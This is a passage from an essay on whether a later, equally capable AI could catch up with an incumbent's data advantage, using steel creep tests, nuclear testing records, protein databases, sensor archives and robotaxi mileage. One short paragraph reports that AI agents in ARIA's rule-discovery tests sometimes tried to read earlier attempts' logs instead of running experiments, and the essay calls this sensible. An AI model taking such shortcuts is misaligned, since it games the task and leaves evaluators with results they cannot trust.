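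A latecomer would start with several centuries of published science, which includes the laws that govern everyday matter. But it would lack results about particular things that only the incumbent has tested, such as a new alloy or drug.

### What simulation costs

Since the laws are known, a latecomer could try to calculate how the new alloy will behave, but the amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of electrons. An exact quantum description needs a number for every combination of the electrons' positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. A water molecule has ten electrons, so it needs 1,000^10, or 10^30, numbers. Each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000. For water, symmetries between the electrons reduce the total by a factor of a few million, which offsets only about two electrons.

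Chemists and physicists therefore use approximations. The most common one, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of the electrons instead of every combination of their positions. The computing time for a standard version grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows roughly with the fourth power in its usual form. If each method took an hour for 100 electrons, 1,000 electrons would take about six weeks with density functional theory and nearly 14 months with GW. But simple versions of density functional theory often put a semiconductor's band gap, which determines the colour of an LED, far too low.

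Better approximations surely exist, and an AI system might find them. For most properties, nobody knows whether they can become accurate enough to replace laboratory measurements. A large quantum computer could avoid the storage problem for some molecules, but a latecomer would have to build it first, which would also cause a delay. A model can also learn to predict results from examples without solving the underlying equations, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins, but somebody has to measure the examples first.

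Chaotic systems pose a different problem, because small errors in them keep growing. If *δ* is the error in the first measurement, Δ the largest error a user can tolerate and *D* the time in which errors double, a forecast stays useful for about

*D* × log₂(Δ/*δ*).

If errors double every two days, a measurement 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Even a perfect model cannot make up for a poor first measurement, so better reasoning helps less here than better instruments.

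rfarell, in *The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on the limits of prediction, concludes that a superintelligence could see further ahead without becoming an oracle. It could still estimate probabilities well and find actions that work out acceptably across many possible futures. That is often enough. An engineer who can't predict the wind on a given day can still design a tower for the strongest wind it is likely to meet. rfarell also notes that only about 600 of roughly 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment, and attributes much of that to research that nobody has yet done, but part of it to limits of this kind.

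Even a rough simulation can rule out poor candidates before anyone tests them. If it rules out 900 of 1,000 alloys, the laboratory has to make only 100. This saves calendar time only if the laboratory could not have tested all 1,000 at once, or if the simulation replaces a whole round of tests.

### Research with few new experiments

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that the need for physical experiments would slow an AI-driven research boom without preventing it. They reason that overall progress is an average across fields, so the faster fields could supply the forecast century of progress in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. They add that fields that depend on experiments could still develop theory, re-analyse existing data and use simulations for some of the work. They think simulations could often be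 used this way in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences.

Their second reason is that experiments would get much better. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing their results. The scarcity would also create a strong incentive to build more laboratories and, later, to run them with robots.

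One rough estimate uses a simple model in which total research effort has to grow about 1,000-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. The requirement rises to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment slowing progress. In the estimate's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, well above that requirement.

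The conclusion depends heavily on an assumed factor of ten for experiments. This assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments at a fixed rate. But if only a three-year test can answer a question, no amount of extra thinking can answer it before the test ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such questions exist, but argue that a few slow questions don't hold back the average.

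An average is a poor guide to a contest between two parties, though. Faster progress in mathematics doesn't help a latecomer that needs a turbine able to withstand 600 °C. If the incumbent has working turbines and the latecomer doesn't, the latecomer's delay depends on how long the slowest necessary test takes. But the latecomer may be able to avoid that test by choosing a different design, just as Canon's design avoided the need for a service network like Xerox's. The more designs that can do the job, the better MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning applies to the contest.

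### Testing hot metal for eleven years in five months

Materials engineers have tried for decades to replace long tests with short ones, and there are records of how well this worked. Hot metal under load slowly deforms, or creeps, until it breaks. Power station designers need to know how much stress a steel can bear for many years. According to *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020), the usual reference is the stress that breaks a sample after 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years.

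Few people want to wait that long for a new steel. Since heat speeds up creep, engineers test samples at higher temperatures and convert the results. The commonest conversion is the Larson-Miller formula,

*P* = *T*(*C* + log *t*),

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *t* is the time to breaking in hours, log is the logarithm to base 10 and *C* is a constant, often about 20. The method assumes that *P* depends only on the stress. Two samples under the same stress should then have the same *P*, even if one is hotter and breaks sooner.

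For a test of 100,000 hours at 550 °C (823 kelvins), log *t* is 5, so *P* is about 823 × 25, or roughly 20,580. At 600 °C (873 kelvins), the same *P* gives a log *t* of 3.57, or about 3,700 hours. A five-month test can therefore replace one of more than 11 years. At 650 °C, the test would take about eight days. Engineers have relied on this, the faster test that Yudkowsky and Soares refer to, for generations.

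The conversion depends strongly on *C*, which engineers estimate from the breaking times they already have. Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, analysed 452 such results for Grade 91, a widely used power-station steel. The high-stress results gave a *C* of about 31, and the low-stress results gave about 20.5. A test of 850 hours at 600 °C appears to represent 100,000 hours at 550 °C if an engineer uses the high-stress value, but only about 22,000 hours with the low-stress value.

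### How the forecasts for Grade 91 went wrong

According to Total Materia's *9–12% Chromium Steels*, an overview from a vendor of materials data, Grade 91 steel came out of an American project in the late 1970s to make pipes and vessels for a fast breeder reactor. Tests of up to about 80,000 hours at 593 °C suggested that it could bear a stress of about 94 megapascals for 100,000 hours at 600 °C. Kimura and colleagues now put the figure at 78 megapascals. The two estimates come from different batches of steel, so the gap isn't purely a forecasting error. But Kimura and colleagues also find that some ways of analysing a single set of data overestimate the steel's strength.

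| Temperature | All results fitted together (MPa) | Low-stress results fitted separately (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 550 °C | 148–154 | 150 |
| 575 °C | 115–116 | 110 |
| 600 °C | 83–87 | 78 |
| 625 °C | 56–60 | 54 |
| 650 °C | 35–39 | 35 |

The figures are estimated strengths at 100,000 hours. At 600 °C, fitting all the data together overstates the strength by 6% to 12%. Lifetime depends steeply on stress, so even a small error in strength can mean a large error in lifetime. By Kimura and colleagues' equation for low stress, steel loaded to 87 megapascals at 600 °C would last about 60,000 hours, not 100,000. Designers use safety margins, so plants wouldn't necessarily fail on that schedule.

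The forecasts went wrong because the steel weakens in different ways under high and low stress. Grade 91 gets its strength from a fine internal structure called martensite and tiny particles that hold it in place. High stress breaks this structure down evenly throughout the metal. The *Catalog* explains that under low stress, the structure breaks down first along old boundaries between the metal's crystals, where deformation gathers. Over long periods, a coarser compound also forms and uses up some of the strengthening particles. Most samples that break quickly are under high stress, so a formula fitted mainly to them describes a different process from the one that eventually breaks the pipe.

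Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) helped expose the problem by running tests for decades. Its predecessor began the programme in 1966 and installed 1,068 creep-testing machines in a Tokyo laboratory, with an emergency generator that kept tests running through four power failures. According to the *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets*, the programme tested 63 types of steel and alloy, and some samples lasted for more than 300,000 hours, or 34 years. In the long tests, the strength of Grade 91 steel fell below the predicted curve.

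In August 2005, more than 25 years after work on the steel began, Kimura, a NIMS researcher, took the Japanese re-evaluation to the American committee that writes the code for boilers and pressure vessels. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) reports that the stresses designers may use were lowered for Grade 91 and two related steels, Grades 92 and 122. The revisions continued as more results came in. *Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Welded Joint* describes the fourth Japanese evaluation of welds in Grade 91; the first was in 2004.

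Other steels produced surprises too. Sawada reports that a martensitic version of a steel with 2.25% chromium was far stronger than a softer version in short tests at 550 °C, but no stronger in long ones, because both had turned into the same soft structure by then. Japanese standards warn that graphite can form in carbon steel above 425 °C, but a sample at 400 °C contained graphite after 232,983.5 hours, nearly 27 years. For a steel with 5% chromium, however, the *Catalog* reports that the long-term results followed almost the same trend as the short ones, so the short tests gave a good forecast.

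### What better reasoning could have saved

Some of the error in Grade 91 came from poor analysis. Kimura and colleagues obtain 78 or 87 megapascals from the same 452 results, depending on whether they separate the high-stress and low-stress tests. They divide the tests at half the stress that causes a small permanent stretch, which corresponds to the point where the metal stops behaving elastically. A very good physicist might have guessed that creep works differently above and below that point, and separated the data years earlier.

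A better reasoner would also have chosen better tests. Kimura and colleagues' equations imply that a sample loaded to the dividing line takes about eight to ten months to break at 600 °C, but only one or two months at 650 °C. Someone who suspected the change in mechanism could have looked for it fairly quickly by testing hotter samples under light loads. Calculations would also have helped. Sawada cites work by Danielsen and colleagues, who computed how different elements affect the tendency to form the harmful compound. It is easier to calculate whether the compound should form than how many years it will take.

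But raising the temperature further brings back the original difficulty. Between 600 and 675 °C, samples that lasted a long time narrowed much less before breaking than those that failed early, a sign that the steel had become less ductile. Kimura and colleagues saw no such drop in ductility at 700 or 725 °C, so an engineer who relied on the hottest and fastest tests would have missed it.

The *Catalog* reports that batches of steel made to the same specification can differ about tenfold in how long they last, because of small differences in the amounts of elements such as molybdenum, nitrogen or boron, or in the size of the metal's crystals. Even with a perfect theory of creep, predicting how long one pipe will last would require measurements of that pipe.

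The long tests also showed the fall in strength, so researchers could look for its cause under the microscope and work out where to divide the data. A stronger reasoner would probably have needed far fewer than 452 results, but it is much less clear that it could have done without the long tests. Without them, the change might have been only one of many that it considered possible, most of which never happened.

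Anyone who builds something to last longer than the tests have run still has to extrapolate. Sawada notes that engineers have estimated the strength of Grade 91 over 60 years for new reactors, but no sample in the NIMS programme has been under load for that long. With the best data in the world, engineers can extrapolate to 60 years from 34 years of testing rather than from five months.

### Equal reasoners with unequal data

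A better reasoner needs fewer experiments, which would help an AI system overtake human laboratories. But when an incumbent and a latecomer reason equally well, the incumbent still has more data. Making both more intelligent could increase or reduce the importance of that advantage, depending on what the data contain.

Suppose human researchers need 100 tests to answer a question, but either AI system needs only ten well-chosen ones. If the incumbent ran all 100 before it became so capable, 90 of them now give it no advantage on that question, because the latecomer needs only ten. Now suppose the incumbent's old records contain a faint pattern that only a very strong reasoner would notice. The incumbent can now find it, but the equally capable latecomer can't, because it doesn't have the records. Reinterpreting old data, the first method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, benefits whoever has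 the most old data. A latecomer that can build or rent the apparatus can use the other five methods.

Both systems know what went wrong with Grade 91, because NIMS publishes its results, and a two-year head start is too short for the incumbent to have run any 11-year tests of its own. Suppose the incumbent has kept samples of a new alloy under load at 600 °C for those two years. By the Larson-Miller formula with *C* = 20, the latecomer can get an equivalent result in about five weeks at 650 °C. If the alloy weakens in the same way at both temperatures, the incumbent's two years of testing have given it a lead of five weeks. If it doesn't, the latecomer's result is wrong, and the hot test alone may not reveal the error.

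The latecomer knows this as well as the incumbent does, so it can wait for a longer test, gamble on the five-week result, or follow the last of Yudkowsky and Soares's six methods and build something that works either way. The required thickness of a thin-walled pipe is inversely proportional to the stress that its steel can bear, so a designer who assumes 78 megapascals instead of 87 needs about 12% more steel. Most latecomers would buy the extra steel rather than wait two years. In a jet engine or a missile, where every extra kilogram reduces performance, the same margin could be a much greater disadvantage. The incumbent's results give it an advantage no larger than what the latecomer loses by taking the best of these three options.

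The latecomer might also try to get hold of existing results. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built tests in which AI agents had to discover hidden rules in simulated worlds by running experiments. In early runs, when logs from previous attempts were visible, the agents sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules afresh. ARIA describes this as a practical lesson and doesn't report how often it happened. The behaviour makes sense, because reading a finished result usually takes less work than running the experiment.

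## What past experiments and deployed sensors are worth

The strategic value of a record of past results is the time and money an equally able rival would need to reach the same predictions without it, regardless of what the owner spent. The incumbent in the battery example took 390 days to find a chemistry that worked, but its record is worth only 156 days, because a latecomer could find the chemistry in that time without it. Against a rival that could afford many more tests, the record is worth 40 days.

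The definition refers to predictions because the latecomer needs to know whether a pipe will hold or a drug will work. It can sometimes calculate the answer or run a faster test without the incumbent's files. Ten thousand readings may save a latecomer years on one prediction and only an afternoon on another, so the size of a record is a poor guide to its value.

### Four times the data for half the error

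Suppose the incumbent has run gearboxes for its robots until they failed, to learn how long they last on average. Individual gearboxes vary, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20% of the average. If they fail independently of one another, the typical error in the estimated average after *n* tests is

error = 20% / √*n*.

| Gearboxes tested | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|
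| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 16 | 5% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

The first 16 tests bring the error down to 5%. Going from 100 tests to 400 lowers it by only one percentage point and uses up 300 more gearboxes. An engineer planning repairs probably needs to know the average to within about 5%, so for this purpose an incumbent with 10,000 results has almost no advantage over a latecomer with 16. The latecomer can also test its 16 gearboxes at the same time.

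Machine-learning systems often improve even more slowly as their data grow. If a model's error falls with the tenth root of the number of examples, a rival with a tenth of the data has an error only about 26% larger.

Extra precision is still valuable where small failure rates compound over many steps. Suppose a chip passes through 1,000 manufacturing steps. If each step ruins one chip in 1,000, about 37% of the chips survive, compared with about 90% if each step ruins one in 10,000. Telling a good step from a bad one also takes a lot of data. If a step ruins a fraction *r* of the chips, the chance of seeing no failure among *n* chips is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. An engineer therefore needs some 3,000 chips in a row without a failure before she can confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A latecomer could collect this data quickly, but only once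 it has a working production line.

### Results that rule a design out

One result showing that a design cannot work can be worth more than thousands of measurements of an average. If a coating flakes off at −20 °C, a single cold test is enough to reject it for Arctic use, however many tests it has passed at room temperature.

The time a latecomer saves by knowing past test results depends on how many designs it can test at once. Suppose there are 20 possible designs for a part, exactly one works, and a test takes a year. The incumbent has already tested 15 designs, and all of them failed. A latecomer that can test five designs at a time needs 2.5 years on average to find the one that works. With the incumbent's list of failures it needs one year, so the list saves it a year and a half on average. If the latecomer can test all 20 designs at once, it needs one year with or without the list,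 and the list saves it only the cost of 15 tests.

Scientists publish their failures much less often than their successes, so a latecomer is unlikely to find them in print. A record of failed experiments is therefore one of the more useful things for an incumbent to keep private. But old failures can also mislead the incumbent. If a coating flaked off only because of an impurity in that year's supply, the incumbent may have rejected a good design, and a latecomer that had never heard of the failure might try the design and succeed.

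### What nuclear tests are still worth

Nuclear tests are an unusually clear example of a large set of experiments that rivals cannot easily repeat. The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Country | First test | Last test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 1949 | 1990 | 715 |
| France | 1960 | 1996 | 210 |
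| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1991 | 45 |
| China | 1964 | 1996 | 45 |

India, Pakistan and North Korea account for another 11 nuclear tests. The American total is often given as 1,054, which includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Those 24 also seem to be part of Britain's 45, so adding the two totals probably counts them twice. If they are, more than half of Britain's tests came from sharing a test programme with the United States.

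The United States has conducted about 23 times as many nuclear tests as China, but the tests did not all measure the same quantity. Most served to develop weapons or study their effects, and many were trials of a particular warhead, so a test of one design may reveal little about another. If every test had measured the same quantity, American estimates would be a little under five times as precise, because precision grows with the square root of the number of measurements.

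China, a latecomer, also needed far fewer tests than the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb. The United States set off its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, seven years and about 30 tests after its first nuclear test. China did so in 1967, in its sixth test, less than three years after its first. The comparison isn't between equals, because China knew from the start that such a weapon was possible and had received Soviet help with its nuclear programme until about 1960, but latecomers usually have some advantage of this kind.

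Since 1992 the United States has relied on computer simulation, laboratory experiments and regular inspection to judge whether its warheads still work. Weapons scientists check a simulation code by running it on an old test and comparing its output with the measurements taken at the time. If the two disagree, the code is wrong somewhere. A country with 45 tests can write equally sophisticated code, but it has far fewer chances to find the errors. Old tests therefore remain useful long after the designs they tested are retired.

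Sandia National Laboratories recently did the same with something less destructive. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how engineers used rockets to drive a prototype truck with mock warheads into a barrier. They plan to use the data to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash. This was the second and last full-scale crash in the programme, so they will have to rely on the simulation for those other kinds.

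Better analysis can also get more information from an old test. In the 2010s a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scanned thousands of decaying films of atmospheric explosions. The team remeasured the films with modern software and found that some published figures were substantially wrong. A rival with equally good software but no films could not have made those corrections.

### Whether new tests would help the leader or the follower

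In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing, telling the Department of War to test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought the order meant explosions and others thought it meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't settle the matter.

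The experts Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Arithmetic supports them. If the United States and China each carried out 50 more tests, the American total would rise by about 5% and the Chinese total would more than double. The ratio between them would fall from 23 to less than 12, though the absolute gap would remain 985 tests. By the square-root law, the typical error would fall by about 2% for the United States and 31% for China.

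This calculation assumes that nobody is testing now, which Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, disputes. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*State Dept*, 2026), he told a Senate committee in March 2026 that Russia and China had carried out underground explosive tests, and that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the charge, and some experts have challenged it. If DiNanno is right, the ratio is already falling and the United States is gaining nothing in return.

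Even then, a test small enough to escape notice presumably yields less information than a full one. The Arms Control Association cites an analysis of a suspected North Korean test in 2010, which found that any explosion small enough to fit the seismic records could not have advanced that country's understanding. China has far more experience and might learn more from a small test. The experts' argument looks stronger on the public evidence, but it depends on facts that only intelligence agencies could settle.

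DiNanno also told the senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out any kind of underground test, and said there had been no discussion of tests in the atmosphere. In October 2026 the United States was still working on how to detect other countries' tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported an experiment with ordinary explosives that should make it easier to detect the kind of muffled test that China allegedly conducts. The United States appears not to have set off a nuclear explosion since the order.

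The American record of nuclear tests has kept its value for three decades largely because of politics. The five countries in the table all signed the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but an open test would still seriously damage a country's diplomatic relations. An AI system's records of battery cells or drug candidates would have no such protection, so a latecomer could repeat the experiments.

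### Protein structures that anyone can download

The Protein Data Bank contains the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which biologists have worked out by experiment since well before anyone could predict them. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. Working out a single structure can take months or years. At the often-quoted average of $100,000 each, replacing all 170,000 would cost about $17 billion.

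Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, the order of its chemical building blocks. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to its training on narrow, specialised data from decades of work. The Protein Data Bank was essential to AlphaFold, and a company without it would be decades behind, but it gave DeepMind no lead because anyone can download all of it for free.

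DeepMind's lead came from its method. AlphaFold's second version won a protein-structure prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020. By the following summer, a group at the University of Washington had a program that was nearly as good. Another group later trained OpenFold from scratch on public data and matched AlphaFold's accuracy. With the same data available, equally able rivals needed only months to a couple of years to catch up.

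The OpenFold group also trained a model on the structures of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full training set, and it lost only a little accuracy. The gearboxes showed the same diminishing returns in a far simpler problem. But this model still had access to huge databases of protein sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that 10,000 structures would have been enough by themselves.

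Drug companies keep many protein structures private, especially those that show how a protein binds to one of their own compounds. There are far fewer of these than public structures, but rivals don't have them. A few thousand private structures of the right kind can therefore give a company a bigger lead than 170,000 public ones.

### A discovery that a laboratory had already made

A dispute in September 2026 raised the question of how much a private record protects its owner when a rival can search public data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had found an unusual biological system in DNA, with only high-level direction from scientists. The system is marked by repeated stretches of DNA, as is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

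*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search that used only existing data. Starting from a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, AI agents looked for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, which is about 20,000 agent-hours, or a little over two years of continuous work for a single agent. They picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed that a pattern of DNA kept repeating next to the gene for one of the enzymes.

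Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that in 2022 another team published measurements of the RNA that a virus produces while it infects bacteria. That team had not been looking for the repeats. Anthropic's scientists later examined these measurements and found that the repeats gave rise to many small RNA molecules. They confirmed this by putting the repeated DNA into ordinary laboratory bacteria.

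Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. The group had spent four years on the work and had been sharing its findings with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he had put drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses into his private account.

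He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he cannot show that it did. He suggests the information may have reached the model through training, but finds it more plausible that scientists gave the search more direction and prior knowledge than the announcement implied. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, so its claim concerns the repeats beside it.

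If Anthropic's account is correct, four years of private work gave the Copenhagen group very little protection on this one finding, because the pattern was in databases that anyone could search. If Mestre's preferred explanation is correct, the search was still quick, but only for a rival whose staff already knew where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If the model had learned from Mestre's drafts, the case would be a leak and would not be evidence of how fast an independent rival could work.

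The four years keep some of their value under each of the three explanations. Anthropic has not shown what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active. Those questions need laboratory work, and the Copenhagen group may be well ahead on them. An agent can spot a pattern in a day, but the months of experiments that follow involve the same waiting as any others.

### Live coverage and archives

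A network of sensors gives its owner live coverage of what is happening now and an archive of what the sensors have already recorded. A latecomer can match the incumbent's live coverage by installing as many sensors of its own, but it cannot record what happened before it installed them.

A latecomer can quickly learn some of what a long record of measurements shows, but not all of it. Charles David Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when it stood at about 315 parts per million. It is now above 425. Anyone with a good gas analyser could measure the current level within a day. A year of readings would reveal how the level falls each summer as northern plants grow and rises again in winter. Showing that the long-term rise has sped up would take decades.

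The record is public, so it gives nobody a lead. If its owner had kept it secret, a rival could drill into the ice of Antarctica, where bubbles contain air from at least the past 800,000 years. Before the bubbles close, the air mixes through loose snow, so even at the best sites a sample is an average over a decade or more. The rival could reconstruct the slow rise since 1958 fairly well, but not the yearly cycle or the brief changes that follow a single warm year in the Pacific. By the definition above, the part of the secret record that shows the slow rise would be worth the cost of a drilling expedition, and the rest could not be replaced with any amount of time or money.

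Missing data do little harm when neighbouring readings can fill the gap. In 1964 a shortage of money stopped Keeling's measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide for a few months. Nobody can now measure the air of that spring, but the carbon dioxide level changes so smoothly that the readings from before and after give a good estimate.

Sensor records of a single event that leaves no trace cannot be replaced later. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and Syria cleared the site within weeks. International inspectors later concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. A satellite launched after the attack could not have photographed it, but a commercial satellite image from 2003 showed it under construction. That image gave its owner no lasting lead, because the company sold its pictures to customers. If the image had been in a private archive,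 a rival could not have obtained it.

More sensors cannot make up for a short archive when all of them depend on the same weather. Suppose the incumbent wants to predict a crop's average yield. Let *σ*₁ be the variation from one year to the next, which affects every farm together, and *σ*₂ the variation between individual fields within a year. With *N* fields under observation for *Y* years, the typical error is

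error = √(*σ*₁²/*Y* + *σ*₂²/(*YN*)).

A latecomer with a million fields has made the second term negligible, but the first term doesn't depend on *N*. A million sensors running for one year record only one year's weather. If *σ*₁ is 15%, the latecomer's error after a year is about 15%, while an incumbent that started two years earlier is at 8.7%. Four years later the figures are 6.7% and 5.7%. The latecomer is still two years behind, but the gap in error has shrunk to one percentage point. The latecomer might shorten the wait by using public weather records, which go back much further than either network.

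### Driverless cars

Fleets of driverless cars combine all these features. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven the most miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, in five urban areas, with about 50 million more each quarter. A latecomer with an equally busy fleet would need about 16 months to match that total.

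Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles and compares its mileage with the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. At that rate, Americans drive as far in about 48 minutes as Waymo's cars have in their entire record. Almost none of that driving is archived, but it shows how quickly a company with sensors in ordinary cars could collect driving data.

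Distance alone seems to be a bad measure of what a company's driving data is worth. In February 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported 200 million driverless miles for Waymo and more than eight billion for Tesla's driver-assistance system. Despite having 40 times the distance, Tesla had begun operating a few robotaxis without a person on board only the month before. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two companies' data, because people supervised Tesla's miles and its customers' cars carry different sensors from Waymo's.

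The kind of prediction matters here too. According to El Español, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets. A latecomer that drove equally well could show that it was safer than people after about five million miles, which a fleet as busy as Waymo's covers in nine days. Over that distance, the latecomer would be expected to have about three injury crashes and human drivers 19, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 100,000 tries.

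Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers. By the same formula as for the chips, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be confident that its cars killed fewer people than average, which would take the same fleet about 15 months. Waymo's archive is therefore worth nine days for one safety claim and more than a year for another. The 15-month figure is only a rough guide, because city streets differ from the roads in the national average.

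Infobae cites several reasons for caution about Waymo's crash figures, which come from the company itself. David Harkey, who heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, though a study by his institute found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Other critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average American car, old ones included, mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

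The area a robotaxi company serves can grow much faster than its store of driving data. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company was adding that area within a week. Entering a new country takes longer because, according to El Español, Waymo first sends out cars with human drivers to map the streets and run tests. Madrid is planned for 2027 and Toronto for 2028. Since Waymo has to collect some of its data afresh in each new place, its lead there over a latecomer is smaller than its total mileage suggests.

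### How far simulated miles can replace real ones

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares millions of road miles a week with tens of billions in simulation. It also explains that the company cannot just replay its recordings, because the recorded traffic cannot react if the software brakes where the original car did not. Recordings therefore become less useful for testing as the software improves and begins to drive differently from the recorded car. Waymo uses simulations in which the other vehicles respond, and it can rehearse events in them that a car might meet once in a million miles on the road.

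The company has an obvious interest in describing its methods as the right ones, but its reasoning is sound. A simulation of this kind needs a model of how other drivers behave, and any mistake in that model affects every simulated mile. The typical error of an estimate from *n* simulated miles is

error = √(*b*² + *v*/*n*),

where *b* is the error that comes from the simulator's mistakes and *v* measures the random variation between miles. Driving another billion simulated miles reduces only the second term. Reducing *b* takes real observations of how people drive, and this is where the archive, or enough new driving, is still necessary.

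In 2025, researchers at Apple tested how much a driving system could learn without any recorded human driving. They trained it on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which every car was a copy of the system itself. It did better than specialised systems on several standard driving tests. The researchers gave it the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so it never had to interpret a camera image. The tests were also simulations, and some reconstructed real traffic that other companies had recorded and released to the public. The designers therefore needed recorded traffic to find out how well the system drove, even though it had learned without any, much as weapons scientists need data from past explosions to check their codes.

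A latecomer could probably build a competent self-driving system the same way, with far fewer than 271 million real miles. It would still need cameras and other sensors on real streets to find the simulator's errors, and to find errors involving the rarest accidents, it might have to drive nearly as far as Waymo has.

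## How quickly a latecomer could build factories

A latecomer that had copied all the incumbent's records would still have to build its own factories. How long that takes depends partly on whose machines it can use.

### What has to be ready before a factory

Suppose the latecomer orders a factory for making robots and starts every part of the job on the first day. The building takes eight months. The machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, take 12 months to arrive and three more to install and test. The connection to the electricity grid takes 24 months, so the factory opens after 24 months, even if the building is finished sooner. If the latecomer brings in its own generators, the factory opens after 15 months, when the machine tools are ready.

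This assumes that the toolmakers can take the order. If they are already at full capacity, someone must first build another toolmaking plant, which takes perhaps 15 months, and the robot factory opens after 30 months in total. The toolmaking plant needs castings from a foundry, the foundry needs metal from a smelter, and the smelter needs ore and a great deal of power.

The more factories a latecomer orders, the more construction steps have to happen in sequence. A single factory can draw on spare capacity across the economy, but a thousand would use that capacity up. The latecomer would then need new mines, metal, machine tools, factories and power, and some of these would have to wait for others. Much of the work can still overlap, because one crew can dig a mine while another builds the smelter for its ore.

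### What it costs to build faster

Dierickx and Cool described the penalty for haste in words and a simple inequality. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, by Gonçalo Pacheco-de-Almeida and Peter Zemsky, derives it from diminishing returns to effort. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, in *Some Like It Free*, a follow-up about when innovators should share what they know, give a convenient special case in which progress at any moment is the square root of spending. Working twice as fast then costs four times as much per month. If a project needs a total amount of progress *Z*, takes *T* years and faces an interest rate *r*, its cheapest schedule costs

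*C*(*T*) = *rZ*² / (e^(*rT*) − 1).

For short projects this is close to *Z*²/*T*. An example is a plant that costs $1 billion when built over four years, with an interest rate of 10%.

| Building time | Cost | Price of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1.0 billion | |
| 2 years | $2.2 billion | $51 million |
| 1 year | $4.7 billion | $205 million |
| 6 months | $9.6 billion | $820 million |
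| 3 months | $19.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

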